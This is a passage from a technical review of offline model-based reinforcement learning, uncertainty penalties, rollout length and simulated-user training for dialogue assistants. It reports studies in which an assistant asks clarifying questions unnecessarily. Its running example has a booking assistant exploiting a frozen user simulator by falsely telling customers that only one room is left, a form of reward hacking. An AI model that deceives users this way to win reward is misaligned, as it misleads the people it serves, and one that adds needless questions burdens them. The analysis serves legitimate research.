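| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the disagreement between the networks with the variability each network predicts. It did slightly better than the measures in MOPO and MOReL, and it changed less when Lu and colleagues added networks to the ensemble. The other two measures they tested, which came from other methods, were nearly useless on the half-cheetah task.

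On the half-cheetah, even the best measure fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when tested on policies that exploit the model. A developer who checks a penalty only on recordings could therefore overestimate how well it will work during training. A policy trained to maximize reward will tend to find errors that the measure misses, because those errors carry no penalty.

The better measures also tracked the model's error more closely than distance from the recordings. The ensemble standard deviation ranked a simulated step from the tenth with the largest errors above one of the other steps 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a step from the tenth farthest from the recordings. This is useful because the policy can then try new behaviour where the model still predicts correctly.

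### Why longer rollouts often did better with larger penalties

Lu and colleagues found that error didn't necessarily grow over a rollout, although the usual reason for keeping rollouts short is that errors build up from step to step. The error rose in spikes, and the simulated robot could return from a bad prediction to a plausible state. Longer rollouts contain more spikes, so they need a penalty large enough to discourage the policy from taking the steps where spikes occur. With such a penalty, longer rollouts give the policy more practice with the consequences of its own actions.

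To test this, Lu and colleagues used 20-step rollouts and the ensemble standard deviation on twelve sets of recordings from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which random actions score about 0 and an expert scores about 100. Their program adjusted $\lambda$ during training to meet the same fixed target for every task. It scored 49.0 on average, 43% higher than MOPO, even though MOPO's settings had been chosen separately for each task.

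They then searched for the best measure, $\lambda$, horizon and number of networks for each task, which raised the average to 65.2. The best horizon was longer than ten steps in nine of the twelve tasks, and the best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08.

The clearest example is a one-legged hopper with recordings from both a mediocre and an expert policy. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, imitating the recordings scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7, despite the argument that it shouldn't do much worse than the recorded behaviour. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0. Lu and colleagues reached 105.8 with the same uncertainty measure as MOPO, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 39.08 and rollouts of 43 steps, so MOPO's low score doesn't necessarily mean its penalty was too large. Their search changed several settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

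Tuning also complicates the comparison between gradual penalties and cut-offs. MOReL, which uses a cut-off, averaged 64.4 on these tasks, and MOPO, which uses a gradual penalty, averaged 36.6, but the tuned gradual penalty did as well as MOReL. MOReL also used a different learning algorithm and, according to Lu and colleagues, a later version of the recordings that gives better results.

### Randomness that more data would not remove

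Two customers can react differently to the same question even if the simulator gives each reaction the correct probability. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and a policy can't exploit it the way it exploits an error. Yu and colleagues designed their measure to include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the ensemble standard deviation also includes both.

In the booking example, this can reverse the effect of the penalty. If the outcome is whether the customer books, and the average predicted probability is $p$, the ensemble standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.449 for asking and 0.357 for pressing. With $\lambda = 1$, asking scores 0.271 and pressing scores 0.493, so the penalty increases pressing's lead. Almost all of asking's penalty comes from ordinary differences between customers. Penalizing only the disagreement between the simulators' success rates, as in the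 first calculation, avoids this.

The robot experiments hardly test the problem. Lu and colleagues point out that research on these methods had so far used only deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Any variability a network predicts there reflects the network's own limitations, so including it can improve the penalty. In MOPO's two hardest tasks, the predicted standard deviation worked somewhat better than disagreement.

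*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few tests with strong randomness, on three simulated fusion-reactor control tasks. Lu and colleagues' method averaged −71.0, worse than the −60.5 of a method that uses no model. A version that also gave more weight to the networks that had best predicted recent steps reached −28.0. Randomness therefore doesn't rule out learning from an ensemble, but the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the poor result of Lu and colleagues' method.

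### When the penalty rejects good behaviour

An uncertainty penalty lowers the estimated value of an unfamiliar strategy until there is data showing that it works. The review *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy trained with such a penalty avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high.

Suppose the booking assistant could also suggest a cheaper hotel nearby, which would succeed with 80% of real users but rarely appears in the recordings. The five simulators estimate its success rate at 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The average matches the real rate, and the standard deviation is 0.141. The policy never selects this strategy, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Pressing scores higher at every $\lambda$, and asking scores highest once $\lambda$ is large enough to reject pressing.

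*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) demonstrates the problem with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's predictions vary about ten times as much for the second machine, so a policy with a large enough $\lambda$ always plays the first, even if the second is much better. A policy trained without the penalty, across all the models in the ensemble, learns to try the second machine briefly and then keep playing the better one. This policy loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if the second machine is better. Ni and colleagues extend this approach to robots by using long rollouts without explicit penalties.

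The example assumes that trying the unfamiliar option does little harm. But an assistant that experiments on real users with a false claim about the last room has already misled them. Some caution is also unavoidable when a method learns only from recordings. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no such method can avoid a loss if the best behaviour lies outside the recordings. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training of language models can increase reward hacking when training later continues online.

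### Choosing λ without real trials

For most of their benchmark tasks, Yu and colleagues tried two values of $\lambda$ and two horizons, and reported the combination with the best final score. They measured that score in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to do without. Such trials take little effort with simulated robots, but for an assistant they require a study with people. If four versions of an assistant differed by only five percentage points in success, comparing them would take nearly 6,000 conversations, by the earlier estimate of almost 1,500 per assistant.

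A penalty weight that worked on one task may not help on another. Lu and colleagues' best values differed by a factor of almost 200 between tasks, partly because the uncertainty measures have different scales. *UNIQ* (2026) observes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, and adjusts it by conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out data to decide how large a given disagreement really is. *UNIQ* applies this to estimates of future reward and doesn't use a dynamics model. The same idea could help with user simulators, but held-out recordings can only calibrate the penalty for conversations similar to the recorded ones, and exploitation tends to happen in conversations that differ from them.

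A developer could also postpone the choice. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats predicted reward and uncertainty as separate goals and trains a set of policies that balance them differently. The developer could then try a few of these with people. In the booking example, the set would include asking and pressing but omit the cheaper hotel, which has a lower average and a larger standard deviation than pressing.

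### Penalizing disagreement about value

MOPO and MOReL measure uncertainty about the next state, but some differences between next states don't matter. If one simulated customer replies "Yes please" and another "Sounds good, book it", the outcome is the same. If the replies are "Yes" and "Yes, if I can cancel", the condition could decide whether the booking succeeds, even though the wording is similar. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* points out more generally that uncertainty about what happens next is a different kind of quantity from reward, so its effect on long-term reward is hard to express.

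Sun et al. (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose a method called MOBILE, which penalizes disagreement about value. Each model $i$ in the ensemble predicts a reward $r^i$ and a next state $s'^i$. A separate network $Q$ estimates the future reward from there, if the policy takes action $a'$. The penalized reward is

$$r - \lambda \cdot \operatorname{std}_i\left[r^i + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s'^i,a')\right]\right]$$

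This penalty does not increase when predicted replies differ in wording but lead to equally good outcomes. Sun et al. found that their measure was much closer to the true error in estimated value than the other measures they tested.

Chen, Xu and colleagues compared methods on the twelve robot tasks. MOBILE averaged 76.5, Lu and colleagues' tuned method averaged 65.2, and MOPO averaged 36.7. These methods differ in more than their penalties, and only MOBILE's score came from a new run. Chen, Xu and colleagues' own method, which uses the same form of penalty, averaged 80.3, and its average dropped when they removed the penalty.

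However, the value-based penalty depends on $Q$. If $Q$ wrongly gives the same value to an honest confirmation and a false one, the penalty can be zero even when the models disagree about which one will satisfy the customer.

Other researchers have moved away from measuring the model's uncertainty. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues, some of whom developed MOPO, call uncertainty estimates from deep networks difficult and unreliable. They use cautious value estimates instead. Lu and colleagues reply that COMBO's better results don't necessarily mean that penalties are the wrong approach, because they could come from implementation details or from poorly calibrated penalties in the older methods. With tuning, their own penalty gave a slightly higher average score than COMBO. In *VIPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) also call such uncertainty estimates unreliable. They train the model to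 agree with values learned directly from the recordings.

### Do penalties work for the reason their inventors gave?

Uncertainty penalties may do more than discourage a policy from exploiting model errors, because policies trained without them can fail even when the model is perfect. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the robot's true dynamics, which reduces all the uncertainty penalties to zero and makes the methods that rely on them identical. On the hopper with mediocre and expert recordings, the score fell from 112.6 with MOBILE's learned model to 6.1 with the perfect one. On the walker, it fell from between 88 and 115 to below 8 on all three sets of recordings. The half-cheetah's scores changed much less.

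Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. These methods estimate the value of a state partly from the estimated value of the next one. Some states can only occur as the last state of a rollout, so training uses their values without ever correcting them. If such a value is too high, the error spreads to earlier states, and the policy starts choosing actions that lead to the overrated state. In a small test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the problem.

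Uncertainty penalties happen to help because these last states tend to be far from the recordings, where the penalty is large. Sims and colleagues also found that, on the walker, the rewards the model predicted during training stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. For exploitation to explain how high the estimated values rose, the predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million. The researchers' method trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. It scored 107.2 on the hopper with the perfect model. With learned models it roughly matched MOBILE, even though it does not penalize model uncertainty.

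This weakens the robot evidence that penalties stop exploitation, since part of the improvement came from fixing a different problem. But removing all model error doesn't test how well a penalty works when the error is large. Sims and colleagues note that models for these benchmarks are highly accurate, and recommend combining their method with an uncertainty penalty where model errors matter more. Over whole rollouts, Lu and colleagues' exploiting policies also had predicted scores much higher than their real ones, so errors in the model itself can distort training even on these robots.

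## How long should simulated conversations run?

A developer can keep simulated conversations short by cutting off a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages and letting the assistant and the simulator continue for a turn or two. Robotics researchers call this a branched rollout. It gives the simulator's errors less time to build up, but the assistant can still exploit an error within a single turn. A very short rollout can also end before the benefit of a good question appears.

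### Branching from recorded states

An early version is Dyna, which Richard Sutton published in 1990 and which amounts to branched rollouts of one step. In 2018, Feinberg and colleagues simulated a few steps from recorded states to get better estimates of those states' value. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained the policy on the simulated steps themselves. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats this loop:

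1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the recorded steps so far.
2. Take a step in the real environment with the current policy and add it to the recordings.
3. Pick 400 recorded states at random and let the current policy act in the model for $k$ steps from each.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated steps, then return to step 2. After 1,000 real steps, return to step 1.

The robot tasks last 1,000 steps. Some earlier methods simulated from the beginning of the task, and errors built up so quickly that researchers tested these methods on shortened tasks. Branching allows rollouts to be short even in full-length tasks.

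*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which adapts MBPO's rollouts to where the model is reliable, points out that the recordings both determine where the model is accurate and supply the starting states. A short rollout therefore stays near the data the model learned from, while still showing what the current policy's actions lead to.

### When is another simulated step worth it?

Janner and colleagues derive a lower limit on the policy's real score. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between the current policy and the one that made the recordings, and $\varepsilon_m$ the model's error on those recordings, both measured as half the $\ell_1$ distance. $J_{\text{branch}}(\pi)$ is the expected total reward when the old policy acts in the real environment up to the branch and the new policy then acts in the model for $k$ steps. With two terms combined, the limit is

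$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{branch}}(\pi) - 2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The first term arises because the old policy chose the starting states, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The last term comes from relying on the model, and it grows with every step. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the last by $(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, and the increase is always larger than the decrease. If the formula is taken literally, the best choice is $k=0$, which means not using the model at all.

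That advice comes from a pessimistic assumption, that the model's error rises by $2\varepsilon_\pi$ as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues measured the rise. The error did grow as the policy moved away from the recordings, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data. If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the current policy, the bracket becomes

$$\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}$$

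Another step now improves the limit as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_{m'} = 0.05$, the best length is seven steps. If the model's error is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero. The limit is too loose to guarantee anything here, because for $R_{\max}=1$ and seven steps it allows a gap of 16.6 when no return can exceed 10. It still shows that the best length depends on how much the policy has changed and how well the model predicts the new policy's consequences.

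### What happened on the robots

For the one-legged hopper, Janner and colleagues got the best results by starting with one-step rollouts and lengthening them to 15 steps during training. On other tasks, they used one step throughout or increased the length to as many as 25. Using only one-step rollouts on the hopper kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, although the model was still fairly accurate over that length, and at 500 steps it was too inaccurate for the policy to learn effectively. Making the same number of updates using only real data sped up learning only slightly. On the four-legged ant, their method, MBPO, needed 300,000 real steps to reach the score that SAC, the same learning algorithm without a model, reached after 3 million.

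Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited the model. The trained hopper policy's scores in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all tasks the model tended to underestimate the real score. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough.

But MBPO kept collecting real data, so a policy that found an error would soon produce data that helped correct it. A frozen user simulator isn't corrected this way. Yu and colleagues also used short rollouts in their offline experiments, yet without an uncertainty penalty, the half-cheetah that had to learn to jump averaged a negative score.

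### Branching a conversation

Suh and colleagues propose the same approach for assistants but don't test it. Three of their simulators already start from a real user's first message. They see branching from real conversations at every turn as the natural extension.

Suppose a recorded customer asked for a hotel in Leeds, the old assistant asked about price, and the customer answered "under £100". The developer cuts the recording there. The new assistant replies, and the simulator writes the customer's next message. Each then writes one more message before the judges score the result. The developer can also branch from the same recording after the customer's first message.

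Wang and colleagues' limit on the sim-to-real gap shows how much this could help. For two turns, an error of 0.05 at each and a maximum reward of 1 per turn, it is

$$2 \times 0.05 + 1 \times 0.05 = 0.15$$

The largest possible return is 2, so the gap is at most 7.5% of that, compared with the 15% calculated earlier for the five-turn conversation. This bound covers only the two simulated turns, not what would have happened after them.

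The calculation also assumes that the error stays at 0.05. If the booking assistant learns to pressure customers, the error rises to 0.8 per turn and the limit rises to 2.4, more than the largest possible return. The simulated customer gives in as soon as the assistant claims that only one room is left, so even a one-turn rollout rewards the claim. Shortening rollouts works best against errors that accumulate, such as a simulated customer who drifts from the original request.

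### Recordings of an older assistant

The recorded part of each conversation contains the old assistant's replies. As training changes the new assistant, it would have reached that point less and less often. Another theorem by Wang and colleagues (their Theorem 3.1) describes how this mismatch grows. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the assistant in the recordings and $\varepsilon_i$ the average $\ell_1$ distance between the two assistants' replies at turn $i$, given the same recorded history. The distance $\Delta_t$ between the histories that the two assistants would produce by turn $t$ satisfies

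$$\Delta_t \le \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\varepsilon_i$$

and the difference in their expected returns satisfies

$$\left|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}})\right| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Suppose that at every turn the new assistant has a 10% chance of giving a reply that the old one never gave. Then $\varepsilon_i = 0.2$, and the histories before the fifth reply can differ by up to 0.8. In this simple case, 34% of the new assistant's conversations would contain at least one such reply by then. The returns can differ by at most 3 out of a possible 5.

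Training is supposed to make the new assistant better than the old one, so a difference in returns isn't bad in itself. But the new assistant practises on histories it would no longer produce, and gets no practice on the ones it would produce. In Wang and colleagues' example, a mathematics tutor makes a small mistake early on. Real students would object or get confused, but the recordings contain only well-guided conversations, so the tutor never practises recovering. A two-turn branch gives it some practice, because the simulated student can object to the first reply and the tutor can correct itself in the second.

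The theorem probably exaggerates the mismatch for free text. Two assistants rarely write exactly the same long reply, so their $\ell_1$ distance can be close to its maximum of 2 even when users would react to both replies the same way. A change of strategy matters more than different wording. For example, if the new assistant asks for the travel dates first, recordings in which the dates are still missing after three turns are of little use to it.

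The developer therefore has a trade-off much like the one in MBPO's formula. Branching late in the conversation requires few simulated turns, but the simulation starts from a history that the new assistant might never reach. Branching near the beginning avoids most of this mismatch but requires the simulator to produce more of the conversation.

### A question needs time to pay off

Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on simulations of only one or two turns may not learn strategies whose benefits come later, such as asking clarifying questions. In research on robots, *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) finds that branched rollouts greatly reduce the error in the estimated reward, but that the best policy at the shortest rollout length takes no account of future rewards.

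*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses a coding request to illustrate the problem. A user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens, but doesn't say which kind of tokenizer to use or how to clean the text. One reply makes several assumptions and provides incorrect code. The other asks about the choices first. A judge given only the replies rates the one with code higher because it looks more complete. Testing the code gives both replies zero, since one is wrong and the other contains no solution. The question scores much higher only when the researchers simulate the next few turns, because the user's answers lead to a correct program.

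Wu and colleagues use this idea to train an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B. For each candidate reply, they run three simulations of up to $w$ further turns and average the scores. Each turn consists of a user message and a reply, and a prompted GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. The score rises with task success and with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and includes a penalty for length.

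They compared windows of one, two and three turns on document editing with rewards for the immediate reply alone. Longer windows generally produced better documents and more efficient conversations, and all three did better than the immediate rewards. Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$ as a compromise between these gains and the cost of simulation. The table shows the results of one of their training methods, which repeatedly compares pairs of the assistant's own replies:

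| Task and measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: word overlap with the target text (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of these three types of assistant, in a conversation of at least eight turns. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9% gave their document one of the highest ratings, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one. Users of the trained assistant also finished 10.4% sooner. So an assistant trained to look only two turns ahead was still useful in much longer conversations.

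By contrast, a fully prompted simulator produced no measurable improvement in Suh and colleagues' human study, even though they adapted its instructions from Wu and colleagues. The short window may have helped Wu and colleagues, but they didn't compare different windows in their human study, and the two studies also differ in the size of the assistant, the reward and the way people judged the results. Wu and colleagues also simulated their training conversations from the beginning, so their experiment tests looking a few turns ahead but not branching from recorded conversations.

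The trained assistant also asked for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, up from 16.3% before training, but also in 27.7% of unambiguous ones, up from 9.6%. One participant in the human study complained of having to repeat information.

### Learning when to ask

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) studies the shortest useful simulated conversation, in which the assistant asks one question, the user replies, and the assistant answers. The paper uses factual questions that several people had answered. If their answers differed, for instance because "football" means different sports to them, each answer stands for a simulated user with a different meaning in mind.

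An assistant first generates six possible clarifying questions. For each, a simulator writes every user's reply, and a model then tries to answer that user. The best clarifying question is the one that leads to the right answer for the most users. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had an existing reward model rank the same questions without seeing what happened next. They trained assistants on both sets of rankings. The scores below combine how many of the expected answers the system found with how many of its answers were correct, on a scale from 0 to 100:

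| How the training questions were ranked | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking (before this training) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| By the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| By the answer after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

This is cleaner evidence for looking ahead than the *CollabLLM* results, because only the ranking differs between the last two rows.

These assistants always asked a question, but Zhang and colleagues also trained versions that could answer directly. Training favored a direct answer whenever it satisfied as many users as a clarifying question did. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly. Answering directly counted as the correct choice only if the question was unambiguous and the model's answer was right. The model chose correctly in 61.9% of cases, compared with 55.4% for choosing at random at the same rate. A separately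 trained classifier was better at recognizing ambiguous questions (59.0% against 53.7%), but using it to decide when to ask led to slightly worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues took two precautions against an easy simulated user. They treated a clarifying question as a failure if the simulated user's reply contained the expected answer, and they used different simulators for training and testing. However, the training simulator had learned from examples written by GPT-4, and GPT-4 played the user in the tests, so the two could share errors. The tests included no human users, and the method allows only one clarifying question, so the tests could not measure any benefit from a second.

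### Wrong values at the end of a rollout

When a rollout stops before the task ends, a value network $Q$ estimates the reward still to come. Sims and colleagues traced the collapse of robot policies with a perfect model to the update that trains this network:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy would take there. The update corrects the value of $s$ but takes the value of $s'$ as given.

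Suppose every rollout has two steps, and one goes from a recorded state A to B and then to D. The updates correct the values of A and B, but if no rollout can reach D sooner, they never correct D's value, which the other two depend on. Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state: some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout, but none can reach it earlier. More simulated data doesn't help, because every new rollout that reaches D also stops there.

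The problem is likely when rollouts are much shorter than the task and start from a limited set of states, as in branched rollouts. In a conversation, D might be a customer's reaction to a second false claim about the last room. If no recorded assistant made such claims and each rollout has two turns, the value network never learns that the customer leaves at the next turn.

Suh and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare the scores of complete conversations, so they don't need to estimate the value of unfinished ones. A developer who cuts conversations short could have a judge score the unfinished conversation instead of training a value network. The judge's errors wouldn't compound as those of $Q$ do, but the judge would still have to predict whether "Sounds good, let me think about it" will lead to a booking.

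### Rollouts of several hundred steps

Ni and colleagues reduce the reliance on $Q$ by making rollouts much longer. After $H$ simulated steps, the estimate of a recorded state's value is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat{r}_j + \gamma^H Q(\hat{s}_H,\hat{a}_H)$$

where the $\hat{r}_j$ are the rewards that the model predicts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 10 in the final value changes the estimate by 9.5 after five steps, 5.3 after 64 steps and less than 0.1 after 512. In exchange, the estimate depends more on the model's predicted rewards, so the model has to stay accurate for longer.

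Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and uses one of them for each rollout. As in MBPO, rollouts can start from any point in the recordings. They stop when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. MOReL gives a low reward at its cut-off, but NEUBAY just ends the rollout and uses $Q$ to estimate the rest. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each network, keeps the predictions from growing out of control. On most tasks that last 1,000 steps, a quarter of the rollouts ran longer than 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

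Stopping sooner was disastrous. The table shows average scores on the twelve D4RL robot tasks when Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement at which rollouts stop:

| Rollouts stop when disagreement exceeds | Average score |
|---|---|
| The highest level in the recordings | 80.1 |
| The level of 99.9% of recorded steps | 69.6 |
| The level of 99% | 45.1 |
| The level of 90% | 22.5 |

With shorter rollouts, the estimated values rose far above what the policies achieved. But these versions had no uncertainty penalty, so the table doesn't show that short rollouts fail when a penalty keeps the estimates down. MOBILE, which has a penalty, averages 80.0 on the same tasks, and VIPO, the best method in the comparison, averages 83.6. Lu and colleagues had already found that longer rollouts can work well with larger penalties.

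Long rollouts didn't help everywhere. In mazes where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best other model-based method averaged 64.9. Ni and colleagues attribute this to recordings that cover too little of what the robot could do, hard-to-predict contacts, and rare rewards. On one set of hopper recordings, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, chose some settings by testing policies in the real environment.

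Conversations are much shorter than these tasks, and most in WildChat have no more than five user messages. A developer can therefore branch after the third message and simulate the rest of the conversation, without having to estimate the value of an unfinished one. For earlier branches, Suh and colleagues suggest adapting the length of the rollout. One way to do this is with NEUBAY's stopping rule. The developer trains several simulators on the same recordings and stops the rollout when their predictions of the user's reaction differ too much. Like an uncertainty penalty, this rule would miss errors that all the simulators share.

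## How much simulated data should be mixed with real data?

No single ratio works in general. In experiments with a ticket-booking assistant, a few simulated conversations for each real one sped up early learning. Larger amounts could ruin an assistant that had already learned to book tickets, especially when the user model stayed frozen. Robotics researchers have trained on batches with anywhere from 0% to 80% real data, but they compared only a few ratios.

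### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Mixing real and simulated data comes from Sutton's Dyna, in which each real step updates both the policy and a model that predicts what happens next. The model then generates $K$ simulated steps, called planning steps, and the policy learns from them in the same way.

The real-data fraction $f$ is the share of each training batch that comes from real experience. It is different from $K$, and both are different from the total amount of each kind of data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 real conversations and has generated nine simulated ones for each, so $K=9$. If training draws at random from all 10,000, $f$ is 10%. The developer can raise $f$ to 50% without collecting or generating more data. Training then uses each real conversation nine times as often as each simulated one, which gives the accurate data more weight but also makes it easier to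 memorize.

### Deep Dyna-Q: five or ten simulated conversations for each real one

*Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied Dyna to booking cinema tickets, simulating whole conversations instead of single steps. After each real conversation, the assistant held $K$ conversations with a learned user model, a small network that predicted the user's next move, the reward, and whether the conversation ended. The researchers first trained this network on 280 labelled human conversations, then updated it after every real conversation.

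In their first experiment, the "real" user was the rule-based simulator that Li and colleagues had published in 2016, so the learned model was imitating another program. The table shows success rates, averaged over five training runs with 2,000 test conversations each:

| Simulated conversations per real one | User model | After 100 real conversations | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
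| 0 | – | 42.6% | 53.1% | 64.8% |
| 5 | Updated | 60.6% | 71.3% | 73.7% |
| 10 | Updated | 66.2% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 | Frozen | 55.4% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
| 10 | Frozen | 58.8% | 62.0% | 64.1% |

Ten simulated conversations worked better than five when the user model kept learning. With a frozen user model, ten were better than five only at first, and in the end were no better than none. This is a concern for current practice because *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists four recent methods for training language model assistants, including CollabLLM and UserRL, that keep the simulated user fixed.

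Even with updates, a simulated conversation helped less than a real one. After 100 rounds, one real and ten simulated conversations per round had the same effect as five real ones, which gave 65.6%, while ten real ones gave 79.4%.

Peng and colleagues then trained assistants with people, who could give up at any time and reported at the end whether the booking had succeeded. They trained each version twice, with 150 real conversations each time:

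| Simulated conversations per real one | After 100 conversations with people | After 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 64.2% |

This is good evidence that simulated conversations can help an assistant that is also learning from people. But the user model was learning from the same people, and the experiment didn't include a frozen user model for comparison.

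The runs labeled "five" and "ten" used those values of $K$ for only part of the training. Peng and colleagues reduced $K$ in the late stages because they found that poor simulated conversations did little harm at first but hurt an assistant that had become good. A likely reason is that an assistant early in training makes gross mistakes, such as repeating the same question, which even a crude user model can discourage, whereas a better assistant's remaining choices depend on details that the model may get wrong.

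### Filtering out unrealistic conversations

Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q*, tried to control the quality of simulated conversations instead of reducing $K$ by hand. They trained a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a conversation is real. The assistant learned from a simulated conversation only if this estimate was between 0.45 and 0.55, a range in which the discriminator could not distinguish real from simulated. The user model kept generating conversations until enough had passed.

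The user in training and in these tests was again the rule-based simulator:

| Simulated conversations per real one | User model | After 100 rounds | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44.7% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| 4 | Updated | 54.7% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
| 4 | Frozen | 58.7% | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| 4 | Updated, with filter | 74.7% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| 9 | Updated | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
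| 9 | Frozen | 34.7% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| 9 | Updated, with filter | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

An assistant trained on nine simulated conversations from a frozen user model for each real one ended up unable to book any tickets. Filtering the simulated conversations prevented this decline and helped most early in training. By the end, however, the assistant trained without simulation did better than both filtered versions.

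It is also unclear whether the discriminator's judgement caused the improvement. With nine simulated conversations, a version with an untrained discriminator succeeded 71.3%, 84.0% and 74.0% of the time, better than the trained filter at all three points. Each figure comes from only 150 test conversations, so differences of up to about ten percentage points could be chance. In a separate test with people, the assistant trained for 100 rounds with the filter did significantly better than those trained without it.

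The collapse with the frozen model shows what can happen when the training user and the test user differ, but not that the model imitated people badly. The model had learned from human conversations, but the test user was a rule-based program, so some of the model's "errors" may have been places where people and the program behave differently.

A realism filter could easily miss an exploit. When the hotel-booking assistant falsely claims that only one room is left, a simulated customer's reply of "OK, book it" looks natural. The discriminator can learn that this reply is suspiciously common only if it has data on how real customers respond to the claim. Su and colleagues' experiment could supply that data because the assistant continued to talk to the "real" user throughout training, but a fixed set of recordings that contains no such claims could not.

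### Choosing when to simulate

*Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar classifier to decide how many conversations to simulate. The classifier scores every turn, and the scores are averaged over the conversation. The assistant continues with simulated users until the average falls below a threshold, then returns to the real user. The number of planning steps therefore changes during training.

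The same program also chooses what the simulated users want. It favours types of request on which the assistant often fails, or which it has rarely met in tests. The results, again with the rule-based simulator as the "real" user, show clearly how the best amount of simulation changes:

| Simulated conversations per real one | After 100 rounds | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.7% | 67.3% | 76.7% |
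| 4 | 62.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% |
| 9 | 68.0% | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| 19 | 33.3% | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Chosen by the switch | 52.0% | 85.3% | 78.0% |

Among the fixed amounts, nine was best after 100 rounds, four after 200, and no simulated data after 300. The switch did best in the middle of training, but by the end its lead over no simulation was too small to mean much. When Wu and colleagues chose the simulated users' requests at random, the assistant learned more slowly, especially in the first 100 rounds. So part of the benefit came from simulating more useful conversations, not from a better ratio. When people tried the assistants after 150 rounds, they also succeeded most often with the one that used the switch.

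The fixed amounts of simulated data did so much worse here than in *Deep Dyna-Q* partly because they were not reduced late in training. The replay buffers also differed, since Peng and colleagues used buffers of equal size for real and simulated turns, while Wu and colleagues made the simulated buffer $K$ times as large.

### How much real data does a batch need?

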